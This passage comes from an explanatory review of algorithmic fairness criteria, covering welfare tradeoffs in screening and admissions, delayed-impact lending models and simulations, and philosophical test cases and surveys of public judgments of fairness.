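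Demographic parity is the crudest criterion, but it avoids the conflict with welfare better than the sophisticated ones do because it adds only one condition. Two cut-offs can therefore satisfy it and fill the available places. The same is true of equal false positive rates. In the admissions example, the college could admit the strongest quarter of each group. This satisfies demographic parity and reaches the frontier, because the target group would get fewer places if the college considered only graduation.

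Equalising false negative rates can reduce the help a disadvantaged group receives when that group has the higher base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a hospital programme that offers extra support to patients with complex needs. They used synthetic records that closely resemble those of a real hospital, with about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients, and assumed the programme had about 1,000 places. Enrolling the patients most likely to have high medical costs gave places to 205 Black patients, and 758 of all those enrolled had high costs. When the researchers equalised false negative rates, only 113 Black patients got places, and 747 of all those enrolled had high costs. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the original policy missed a smaller share of them, and equalising the rates meant setting a higher threshold for Black patients. Demographic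 parity produced the same result.

Among women aged 25 to 34, by contrast, Black patients had lower costs, and each parity criterion gave them more places. A hospital could therefore apply a criterion only where it helps the disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that many policies would help that group in such cases, and that equal error rates do not make any one of them the right choice.

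### How a causal criterion can force a lottery

In the admissions example, the only policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of score or race.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose applicants belong to group A or group B and have either high or low scores. High scorers in group A have the best chance of admission, at 20%. If one of them had belonged to group B, with different schooling, they might have had a high score with probability 70% and a low score with probability 30%. The criterion requires their average chance of admission in that world to be 20% as well:

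0.7 × (chance for high scorers in B) + 0.3 × (chance for low scorers in B) = 20%

Nobody's chance is above 20%, so the average can be 20% only if both chances are exactly 20%. A low scorer in group A would have had a 20% chance as a member of group B, whichever score they had, so the criterion requires the college to give them 20% too. Everyone ends up with the same chance, as they would in a lottery.

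The argument works because race affects test scores and the college knows nothing else about its applicants. If the college also knew their ages, and race had no effect on age, it could choose students by age, but it would still have to ignore their scores. Few people who want to remove the effects of unequal schooling want colleges to choose students this way.

The result has exceptions. If belonging to the other group would change every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could correct for the difference by setting the two cut-offs that many points apart, similar to the insurer's correction in the red-car example. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, because unequal schooling affects people differently. Some versions of path-specific fairness compare broader classes of applicants and also avoid the lottery, but the policies that satisfy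 them still typically fall short of the frontier.

A real college also has much more information about applicants than race and a test score, and race may not affect some of it. The theorem is therefore a better guide to what the strict criterion requires than to what would happen at a college that adopted it.

### Whose costs and benefits

All these results depend on assumptions about what people value. In the diabetes example, the assumptions are that the test costs everyone the same and that early treatment is worth the same to everyone. If patients in one group lose more wages when they take time off, or get worse treatment after a diagnosis, that group should have a different cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this and say the best rule is then to screen each person whose own expected benefit is positive. A policy that enforced parity would match that rule only by chance.

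The diabetes example is also unusually favourable to the argument, because the person who bears the burden of the test also gets the benefit. A jailed defendant is harmed by detention while other people benefit. If a court raised its cut-off for Black defendants to equalise false positive rates, some Black defendants who would otherwise have been jailed would go free, and they would clearly gain. The extra crimes would harm other people, some of whom might also be Black. The policy could therefore be bad without harming everybody.

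Corbett-Davies and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a single cut-off may not be best when decisions have wider effects, as in lending, where different standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, or in education, where a diverse class may benefit every student. They doubted that the usual criteria would help in such cases and suspected that using them could make matters worse.

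The admissions theorem assumes that committee members agree on the order of applicants within each group, but they may not. A student who is very likely to graduate might have graduated from another college anyway, so a member who wants to raise the number of graduates overall might prefer applicants for whom admission makes the most difference. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also do not prove a more general version, in which the value of admitting someone depends on how that person turns out and not just on what the college can see.

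The theorem also counts a policy as available if the college has enough places for it. Since the US Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's admissions system in 2023, American colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions. They therefore can't lawfully use separate cut-offs by race, which rules out many of the better policies in the simulation. They can still pursue economic or geographic diversity, for example, and the same reasoning would apply to those goals.

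A threshold rule also needs good estimates of risk. Suppose a bank estimates risk from postcodes alone because it wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who tend to live in areas with more defaults. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the bank's scores are calibrated. Even with the same cut-off for everyone, the bank turns away Black applicants who would have qualified on their own records. Careless data collection can have a similar effect. In one experiment, Corbett-Davies and colleagues added errors to the recorded age and body mass index of Asian patients. The scores remained calibrated, but the share of Asian patients above the cut-off rose from 81% to 97%, and many of them would have had unnecessary tests.

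Label bias is harder to fix, and it distorts both threshold rules and error rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that satisfying a formal criterion does not generally solve it.

### Equality as a goal in itself

Whether one policy dominates another depends on which goals are counted. The admissions committee cares about graduation and diversity. If one member also thinks it wrong for unequal schooling to affect anyone's chances, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness serves that goal better than the alternatives, so the members no longer all prefer another policy. The theorem then shows that following this principle means admitting fewer students from the target group and a less prepared class. A member could accept that tradeoff without making any mistake in reasoning.

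Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that someone might favour a fair process on principle. They object that supporters of the formal criteria have often not explained what the moral principle is, and that without one, people should judge policies by their effects. The objection is persuasive for diabetes screening. A test is only useful for finding disease, so it is hard to see why anyone would value equal testing rates for their own sake, and equalising them without helping anyone is levelling down. The objection is less persuasive for jail, where unequal false positive rates mean that innocent people in one group are more likely than those in another to be jailed for everyone else's protection.

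Dividing help equally between groups sometimes reduces its total benefit only slightly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city that spends $10,000 on free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss their hearings and risk arrest. It has 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents with court dates, and the Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. If the city tries only to maximise attendance, 730 more people get to court than would without the rides, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives Black residents half the rides, the increase is 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues don't consider either choice the correct one. Many people would probably accept 20 more missed hearings in exchange for an equal share of the help.

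The results also concern particular criteria, not mathematical measures of fairness in general. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) returns to the admissions example and proposes a measure based on how decisions affect people's lives. Many of the policies on the frontier satisfy this measure perfectly.

### How much people lose

Institutions rarely require exact parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate versions of the criteria, but how well it applies depends on the case. At a cut-off of 1.5%, the clinic screens white Americans at 85% of the rate for Asian Americans, so the best policy already satisfies the looser version of demographic parity, which requires a ratio of at least 80%. In the hospital programme, the best policy enrols white patients at about half the rate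 of Black patients. Reaching a ratio of 80% would cut the number of Black patients enrolled from 205 to about 140.

Even exact parity may do little harm if it only affects people close to the cut-off. A cut-off of 1.5% implies that early treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. On average, an Asian American with a risk of 2% who misses a test loses a third of the cost of a test, and a white American with a risk of 1.25% who gets one loses a sixth. If a test costs $100, including the time it takes, these losses are about $33 and $17. Parity would change the decision for only about 6% of each group.

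Coots and colleagues did a full calculation of this kind for blinding, using about 18,000 people from the same survey. They also assumed that a test costs $100 and that detecting diabetes is worth 70 times as much. Adding race to the model was worth only about $1.50 per person on average. The gain was nearly $8 for Asian Americans, $1.60 for white Americans, and around five cents for Black and Hispanic Americans. Most people got the same recommendation from both models, including 84% of Asian Americans and 93% of white Americans. The rest were mostly close to the cut-off, where a test's expected benefit is about equal to its cost. Sharad Goel co-wrote both this analysis and the main critique, so the finding doesn't come from the critique's opponents.

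The loss is larger than average for the people whose decisions change. If including race changes the recommendation for 16% of Asian Americans, the gain is nearly $50 for each person in that 16%. The estimate also assumes that detection is worth the same in every group, and Coots and colleagues expect the gain to be larger if it isn't. Blinding would also do more harm if tests were scarce. If the budget covered tests for only the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off would rise to about 6%. People near the cut-off would then gain much more from a test, and Coots and colleagues estimate that the benefit of including race would be about ten times as large for racial minorities.

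Blinding may have civic value despite these losses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worry that race-specific risk estimates could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and that sex-specific estimates could make courts appear to hold men and women to different standards. Coots and colleagues conclude that the medical benefits of including race may not justify doing so where there are important reasons to avoid it, such as keeping patients' trust.

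The economist Charles Manski is less willing to give up accuracy. His *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues that leaving out race lowers patients' well-being whenever it changes the best decision. Some patients may take offence at the use of race, but Manski knows of no research on how many do, and thinks that even they might accept it if the health benefits were large enough. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities. For diabetes screening, figures from Coots and colleagues suggest that a race-blind model would be worth using if Asian patients valued it at more than about $8 each on average, and white patients at more than about $1.60.

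## Models of what happens after the decision

The calculations in the previous section put a fixed value on each decision, but a decision can also change a person's later prospects. Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record, and defaulting makes it harder to borrow again. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of lending that includes such effects to examine whether fairness criteria leave a disadvantaged group better off. The paper calls these effects the delayed impact of a decision rule.

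### The lending model

A bank receives applications from two groups. Group A is disadvantaged and tends to have lower credit scores. The bank uses the scores to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, sets a cut-off for each group, and lends to everyone above it. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, while people who don't get a loan keep the same score. Let π(x) be the share of a group with score x, τ(x) the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) the average change in score for a borrower who starts at x. The group's average score then changes by

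Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

In the paper's simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. For someone whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The expected change in a borrower's score is positive when p, the probability of repayment, is above two-thirds. A default can cost the bank the money it lent, while a repaid loan earns only interest. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit is proportional to p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so it lends only when p is above 80%. Extra loans to people between two-thirds and 80% would cost the bank money but raise the borrowers' scores on average. Loans to people below two-thirds would cost the bank money and lower the borrowers' scores on average.

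Liu and colleagues plot a group's average score change against the share of the group that gets loans, and call the result the outcome curve. The bank lends to the safest applicants first. If 20% of applicants in group A have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 75% chance and 60% have a 50% chance, it lends to them in that order. The curve therefore rises to a peak and then falls.

| Share of group A that gets loans | Average score change | Region |
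|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 | Relative harm (too few loans) |
| 20% | +10.5 | The bank's most profitable choice |
| 40% | +14.25 | Relative improvement (the peak) |
| 50% | +10.5 | Same result as the most profitable choice |
| 60% | +6.75 | Relative harm (too many loans) |
| 78% | 0 | Stagnation |
| 90% | −4.5 | Active harm |

Active harm means that the group's average score falls. Relative harm means that the group does worse than it would if the bank simply maximised profit, even if its average score rises. Relative harm matches the definition of harm in the first section. Maximising profit never causes active harm in this model as long as the bank is more cautious than the borrowers need it to be.

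### Where the criteria can lead

Liu and colleagues studied demographic parity and equal opportunity. In their lending model, equal opportunity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. Either criterion can help or harm group A.

| Result for group A | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | Possible, for a middle range of group sizes | Possible, for a middle range of group sizes |
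| Active harm | Possible if group A is small and lending to it at group B's usual rate would lower its average score | Possible if group A is small and approving as many of its repayers as the bank usually approves in group B would lower its average score |
| Relative harm from too few loans | Impossible if the bank already approves a smaller share of group A | Possible if the bank already approves a larger share of group A's repayers |

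Group size matters because the bank satisfies the criterion in whichever way loses it the least profit. Suppose 90% of group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a constraint, the bank lends to 90% of group B and 20% of group A. To equalise the two lending rates, it has to make unprofitable loans to group A or give up profitable ones to group B.

- If group A makes up less than a quarter of applicants, the bank lends to 90% of both groups, and group A's average score falls by 4.5 points.
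- If group A makes up between a quarter and two-thirds, the bank lends to 40% of both groups. This is the best result for group A, but many people in group B who would have repaid lose their loans.
- If group A makes up more than two-thirds, the bank lends to 20% of both groups. Group A gains nothing and group B loses most of its loans.

Equal opportunity is slightly safer in this example, since it causes active harm only if group A makes up less than about 20% of applicants. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for groups whose score distributions are identical except that group A's is shifted down by a fixed amount. Under some further conditions, demographic parity causes active harm at some group sizes where equal opportunity doesn't, and the reverse never happens. With other distributions, equal opportunity can cause active harm where demographic parity doesn't.

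Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if repayment chances vary widely within that group. Suppose 30% of group A have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, while half of group B have an 85% chance and the other half have a 60% chance. The bank approves 30% of group A and 50% of group B. It therefore approves 89% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 59% of those in group B. If group A makes up a fifth of applicants, the cheapest way for the bank to equalise these two rates, as equal opportunity requires, is to cut group A's overall approval rate to about 20%. The hospital programme in the previous section had the same problem.

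The criteria look better if the bank underestimates group A's chance of repaying, since it then lends too little to begin with. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct policy, in which the bank decides how much profit it can give up and chooses the approval rate that raises group A's average score the most within that limit. In the first example, a bank that could give up enough profit would lend to 40% of group A and leave group B alone. The bank would have to know how loans affect borrowers to do this.

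### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the actual repayment rates of Black and white borrowers at each score. They assumed that 18% of the population was Black. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on Black borrowers as maximising profit.

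When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither criterion caused active harm. Such a bank lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it turns away more people whom a loan would help. It also loses more on each risky loan, which discourages it from satisfying either criterion by lending to people who are likely to default.

A loan can also turn a borrower into a better customer. In the main simulation, someone with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, although the bank only breaks even. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that such gains can make a fairer policy better for the lender too. It considers policies that focus on the worse-off group and never lower anyone's approval rate. Under these policies, if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them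 cheaper to serve later than rejecting them would, giving fairness too little weight also hurts the lender. If the policy can also lower the advantaged group's approval rate, the lender benefits only if its gain on one group outweighs its loss on the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's results can improve because its applicants are doing worse. If the lender measures success by accuracy, applicants whose finances have collapsed improve its results, because it can easily predict that they won't repay.

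### A test with trained models

*Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with machine learning models. The researchers generated 100,000 loan applicants from the same 2003 data, 12% of them Black and 88% white. They trained four common types of model to predict repayment from credit score and race, with and without each of five fairness constraints. They then calculated how the resulting loans would change applicants' credit scores, again using 75 and 150 points.

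The constraints worked as intended. Without one, a decision tree's approval rates for the two races differed by 49 percentage points. Demographic parity reduced the gap to less than half a point, while accuracy fell from 88% to 85%. But demographic parity had the worst effect on Black applicants' credit scores in all four model types. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal false positive rates also left Black applicants worse off than no constraint did. White applicants' results hardly changed.

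The exception was a constraint requiring equal accuracy for both races, which had little effect on Black applicants. It lowered the decision tree's overall accuracy by about three points, roughly the drop one would expect if the model had closed the gap by making more mistakes about white applicants.

The design of the experiment explains part of the result. A model trained for accuracy approves people with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but a loan starts to help the borrower only at two-thirds. The bank in the main simulation by Liu and colleagues required an 80% chance, so some of the people it turned away would have benefited from a loan. The model in this experiment turned away hardly anyone who would have benefited, so almost any loan added by a fairness constraint was likely to do harm.

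Jorgensen and colleagues tried other score changes with the decision tree. With an average gain of 100 points for repayment and an average loss of 100 for default, a loan raises an applicant's expected score if the probability of repayment is above 50%. Only demographic parity then lowered Black applicants' average score, though four of the five constraints still did worse than no constraint. With a gain of 150 and a loss of 75, the threshold falls to one-third. The differences between the constraints shrank, but demographic parity still gave the worst result. When the researchers made Black applicants 88% of the data, the models with and without constraints gave similar results, which fits the finding that small groups are most at risk.

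### When the lender can't use the trait

The models so far let the lender consider race, but in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or sex. In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) compare lenders that can use such attributes with lenders that can't, under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. They assume that the lender makes the best decisions it can within the constraint, so their results don't depend on a particular training method.

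If the lender can use the trait, the best way to satisfy any of these constraints is to lower the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group's approval rate therefore never falls, and the advantaged group's never rises. This holds for both exact and approximate parity.

If the lender can't use the trait, it has to adjust its decisions using other characteristics that are more common in one group. This also affects members of one group who have characteristics typical of the other, whom Yang and colleagues call masked candidates. The constraint can then help or hurt either group, or both.

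Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from group B and 20 of 100 from group A live in the north of a city, and everyone else lives in the south. People in the north have an 82% chance of repaying a loan, and people in the south have a 40% chance. A bank that requires at least an 80% chance of repayment lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so it approves 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

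A regulator now tells the bank to reduce the gap to 30 points. Loans in the north barely make a profit, while loans in the south would lose a lot of money, so the bank's cheapest option is to reject half the applicants in the north. Approval rates fall to 40% for group B and 10% for group A. The 20 members of group A who live in the north are masked candidates, and half of them lose their loans because they live where most of group B lives.

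The opposite can also happen. If the chances of repaying were 95% in the north and 79% in the south, the bank would do better to lend to half of the south. Approval rates would rise to 90% for group B and 60% for group A.

Yang and colleagues count approval as the benefit, while Liu and colleagues count the later change in credit scores. This difference explains why the result for lenders that can use the trait seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that parity can harm the disadvantaged group under the same conditions. In the earlier example with a small group A, demographic parity raises the group's approval rate from 20% to 90% but lowers its average score by 4.5 points, which is a benefit by the first measure and a harm by the second.

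Yang and colleagues recognise this danger. They prove that when a constraint changes a trait-aware lender's decisions, precision (the share of borrowers who repay) never rises for the disadvantaged group and may fall. In the example, it drops from 90% to 64% for group A. If repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a group's average score falls whenever fewer than two-thirds of its borrowers repay. Group A's average score therefore falls, and the two papers agree on this outcome.

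They also define disadvantage differently. Yang and colleagues treat a group as disadvantaged if it has the lower value of whichever rate the criterion equalises. In the example of the very unequal group, group A has fewer approvals, but a larger share of its members who would repay get loans, so it counts as advantaged under equal opportunity. Their theorem therefore allows its approval rate to fall. For loans, the change in borrowers' finances is the better measure of benefit, although approval matters more if people value access to credit for its own sake.

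### When people respond to the rule

In the models above, people don't change their behaviour in response to the rule. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, they do. Each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as reporting their income honestly, and complying has a personal cost c. An institution sees an imperfect signal of what the person did and makes a favourable or unfavourable decision. Let r be the stakes, meaning how much better off a person is with the favourable decision. If TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for people who comply, and FPR the chance for people who don't, then a person complies when

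c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

Equal error rates make the bracketed term the same for both groups. But if complying is generally harder for one group, fewer of its members will comply, so base rates and precision will differ between the groups. The institution can fix this by raising the stakes of the decision for that group until both groups comply at the same rate. The paper proves that some combination of decision rule and stakes always achieves this without discouraging compliance, though the same decision may then have different consequences for different groups.

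In one of the paper's examples, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y would comply without any incentive, and Y's costs are uniformly higher. Adding an incentive for Y alone brings both groups to 50%. In another example, the groups again start at 50% and 16%, but costs vary more within X. A strong incentive, equal for both groups, then raises compliance to 84% in each.

In a third example, 50% of group X and 84% of group Y would comply without an incentive. If the stakes have to be equal, the institution can equalise compliance only by rewarding people for breaking the rule, which reduces compliance to 16% in both groups. Error rates and precision are then equal, but the policy defeats the institution's purpose.

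Compliance is also a poor measure of welfare. In the model, a larger benefit for honest taxpayers has the same effect on behaviour as a larger fine for people the institution judges dishonest, but taxpayers would much prefer the benefit. The model applies only where people can still change what they do, so it does not cover past crimes or medical diagnoses.

People may also stop applying for loans. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which past decisions affect how often people apply. A lender trained to satisfy equal opportunity met the criterion early and then went back to maximising profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender trained to close the wealth gap between the groups lent to nearly everyone and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. But defaulting has no consequences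 for borrowers in this simulator, so it can't reproduce the harm that Liu and colleagues found from too many loans.

Institutions also respond to constraints. Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to encourage lenders to collect better data. In a 2022 economic model summarised in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), parity requirements may instead lead firms to invest less in accuracy, leaving everyone worse off, including the protected group. Liu and colleagues cite a more favourable model by Hu and Chen, in which demographic parity in temporary jobs leads to lasting equality in permanent ones.

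### What models can show without data on borrowers

Researchers can use a model to prove that a criterion doesn't automatically protect the group it was meant to help, and to identify the conditions under which it fails, but not to establish how often real lenders meet those conditions. Historical data can't settle this either, because they come from whatever lending rule was in force at the time. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that researchers therefore usually combine real credit scores with assumed effects of lending. That paper assumes that a borrower moves up one of ten score levels after repaying and down one after defaulting.

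These assumptions determine which loans count as harmful. The table shows the chance of repaying above which a loan helps the borrower on average.

| Source | Effect of repaying | Effect of defaulting | Loan helps above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues; main test by Jorgensen and colleagues | +75 points | −150 points | 67% |
| *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* | +1 level | −1 level | 50% |
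| Alternative test by Jorgensen and colleagues | +150 points | −75 points | 33% |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | No change | 0% |

The results also depend on the assumption that rejection does applicants no harm. Suppose people who can't get a bank loan turn to more expensive lenders and lose 30 points on average as a result. With the original figures of 75 and 150, a bank loan would then be better than a rejection for anyone with more than a 53% chance of repaying, so some of the loans that the original model treats as harmful would help.

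A credit score is itself a proxy for welfare. Someone who defaults on a loan that paid for urgent medical treatment may still be glad they borrowed, while someone who skips meals to repay a loan may not be.

Experiments with real borrowers would be more informative but are hard to justify. Palit and colleagues point out that measuring long-term harm to a protected group would mean using rules the researchers expect to fail. A more limited trial might be acceptable. A bank could approve a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off, where Liu and colleagues' model predicts that loans help. It could then compare their finances over several years with those of similar applicants it turned away.

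## Test cases and surveys on what people judge fair

Researchers compare fairness criteria with people's own judgments, because even complete data on borrowers' finances wouldn't settle whether a lending rule was fair. Philosophers invent cases where the right answer seems obvious and check whether a criterion gives it. Computer scientists and psychologists describe algorithms to members of the public and ask which ones are fair.

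### Hedden's two rooms

Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) tests eleven criteria against one invented case. Each person gets a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each label as that person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. No other method would do as well on average, but the algorithm still makes mistakes, because a coin with a 75% chance of heads sometimes lands tails.

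In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. The table shows what happens if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (predicted heads, landed heads) | 9 | 6 |
| False negatives (predicted tails, landed heads) | 1 | 4 |
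| False positives (predicted heads, landed tails) | 3 | 4 |
| True negatives (predicted tails, landed tails) | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and looks only at the labels, which are clearly the right thing to look at. But it satisfies only one of the eleven criteria, calibration within groups. It violates the other ten, including demographic parity, both kinds of error-rate parity, equal precision and Hellman's ratio test. The violations are due to inframarginality. The coins in room A are far from the 50% cut-off and those in room B are close to it, so the same standard produces more mistakes in room B. The impossibility theorems don't explain the violations, because the two rooms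 have equal base rates.

Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require any of the ten criteria. But a violation can still be evidence that an algorithm is using information it shouldn't, and a calibrated algorithm can be unfair in other ways. Hedden also accepts that an institution can have good reason to modify a fair algorithm if using it would hurt a disadvantaged group and nobody can prevent the harm another way.

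Critics object that the case is too unlike real decisions. *People Are Not Coins*, a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria aren't necessary in every system but argues that they may be necessary in some of the most widely used ones. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, whereas a bank has to estimate an applicant's risk from other people's records. Race also affects people's schooling, income and arrests, whereas the rooms have no effect on which coins people hold. Hedden concedes that the case is unrealistic but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary.

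That reply is correct, but the criteria are still more useful than the case suggests. If thousands of people went to the two rooms at random, both rooms would almost certainly contain nearly the same mix of coins, and the violations would almost disappear. A large violation between two large groups is therefore a sign that something other than chance sorted people into them.

Another objection is that predicting coin flips doesn't affect anyone. Hedden answers that people could win or lose money depending on the predictions, and the algorithm would still be fair. That answer is less convincing when the stakes are high. If a court jailed everyone whose coin was predicted to land heads, it would mistakenly jail 40% of the people in room B whose coins landed tails, compared with 30% in room A, even though nobody had discriminated against room B.

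*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues against calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. It claims that people don't normally think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased, and that there is no good reason to judge algorithms differently. In Hedden's own variation on the case, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has a 30% chance, so calibration requires judging people by their room. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges individuals by their group's average because individual information is missing. If calibration and blinding conflict in this way, Hedden is inclined to give up blinding.

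### Cases against calibration and counterfactual fairness

Castro argues that a fair rule can violate equal false positive rates, calibration or counterfactual fairness, and that an unfair rule can satisfy them. The table gives an example of each. The law school example comes from Castro, O'Brien and Schwan's *Fairness and Machine Fairness*.

| Criterion | Seems fair but violates it | Seems unfair but satisfies it |
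|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | A court offers free counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. It wrongly flags more men than women, but they can decline. | A court jails women at a lower level of risk than men, so that the rates match. |
| Calibration | Police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. A score corrects for this, so it no longer matches arrest rates equally well for both races. | A score matches arrest rates equally well for both races, and so reproduces the bias in policing. |
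| Counterfactual fairness | An employer requires fluent Spanish. Every applicant had the chance to study it, but many Hispanic applicants learned it at home. | A law school selects students who took a pre-law course. Only one of two high schools offers it, and chance determined who went there. |

The counselling example is weaker than some of the others. It counts against requiring equal false positive rates, but when being flagged leads to help, the false negative rate matters more. Another hypothetical tool in Castro's paper misses 11% of future offenders in the higher-risk group and 33% in the lower-risk group. If the counselling tool had the same false negative rates, women who needed counselling would be three times as likely to miss out as men who needed it, and the rule would look less fair.

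The calibration examples depend on label bias. The corrected score is badly calibrated for arrests, but it could be perfectly calibrated for crimes, the outcome the court cares about. A defender of calibration can therefore agree with Castro about both examples and insist that calibration be measured against the right outcome.

These examples fit Castro's view that the criteria check only whether an institution applies its rule impartially. Castro still thinks the criteria can help detect problems. For instance, if a calibrated tool has unequal false positive rates, there is probably some underlying inequality between the groups, which is a reason to check whether the tool makes it worse.

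Castro and colleagues trace the disagreement to different ideals of equality. One is that the best-qualified applicant should get the job. A second is that everyone should also have had a sufficient chance to become qualified, and a third is that nobody should be worse off through no choice of their own. Blinding, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness each fit some of these ideals in some situations, but none fits any ideal in every situation. People with different ideals can still agree on a measure for a particular decision.

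### What the public prefers

A philosopher's test case persuades only people who react to it as the philosopher does. Surveys measure how common a reaction is, but respondents have supported several incompatible fairness criteria.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found strong support for demographic parity. They tested two scenarios, crime prediction and skin cancer prediction, and recruited 100 workers for each from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed the race and sex of ten people, what happened to them, and what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted. Participants chose which algorithm they considered more discriminatory. After at most 20 questions, a program worked out which of four fairness criteria best matched each person's choices. Demographic parity was the best match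 for 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the skin cancer scenario. The other three criteria together accounted for 6% and 3%, and the program couldn't confidently classify the rest.

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) found more support for equal false positive rates in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness*. They asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to compare two models for granting bail. Participants saw bar charts in which one model treated Black and white defendants equally on one measure but not on another, and the second model did the reverse. When Black defendants had the worse rates, 57% of participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, and 18% preferred equal accuracy. The figures were 54% and 15% when white defendants had the worse rates. When white defendants were at a disadvantage, participants also preferred equal false positive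 rates to demographic parity, by 47% to 16%. They had no clear preference between the two when Black defendants were at a disadvantage.

Participants in a study of loans cared more about individual merit. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) asked 200 people, and then another 1,800, how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. They rated an equal split, a split in proportion to the repayment rates, and giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. They generally rated the proportional split as fairest. The paper calls this "calibrated fairness", but it has little to do with calibration between groups.

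In the larger study, participants also learned the applicants' race. When one man's repayment rate was 90% and the other's was 10%, participants thought it fairer to give all the money to the applicant with the higher rate than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action.

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested how 1,193 Americans judge affirmative action by algorithms. Each person read about an algorithm for choosing job candidates or for granting bail. Some read that it treated everyone equally, others that it gave priority to historically marginalised groups or to privileged ones, and a control group read nothing about how it treated different groups. Participants rated equal treatment well above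 either kind of priority. In hiring, they rated priority for marginalised groups above priority for privileged groups, and liberals supported priority for marginalised groups more than conservatives did. In bail decisions, participants on average disliked both kinds of priority about equally. Telling people about past injustice made no measurable difference.

Most of these studies provide little evidence on whether members of affected groups judge fairness differently. In Srivastava and colleagues' crime scenario, demographic parity matched the judgments of 82% of white participants and 72% of others, a difference too small to be reliable in a sample of 100. Harrison and colleagues had too few non-white participants to compare. The clearest evidence comes from Lima and colleagues, who found that non-white participants considered bail algorithms that favour marginalised groups fairer, and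 trusted and supported them more, than white participants did. The two groups' ratings of the other algorithms didn't differ measurably.

People themselves subject to a decision may not notice unfairness between groups. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) put participants in this position and found, in one experiment, that neither the model's fairness between groups nor its bias towards a participant's own group reliably affected how fair that person thought it was.

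### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which criteria the researchers tested. The main test by Srivastava and colleagues left out equal false positive rates, the criterion that did best in the bail study. When they removed demographic parity and added other criteria, the program couldn't confidently match most participants with any of them.

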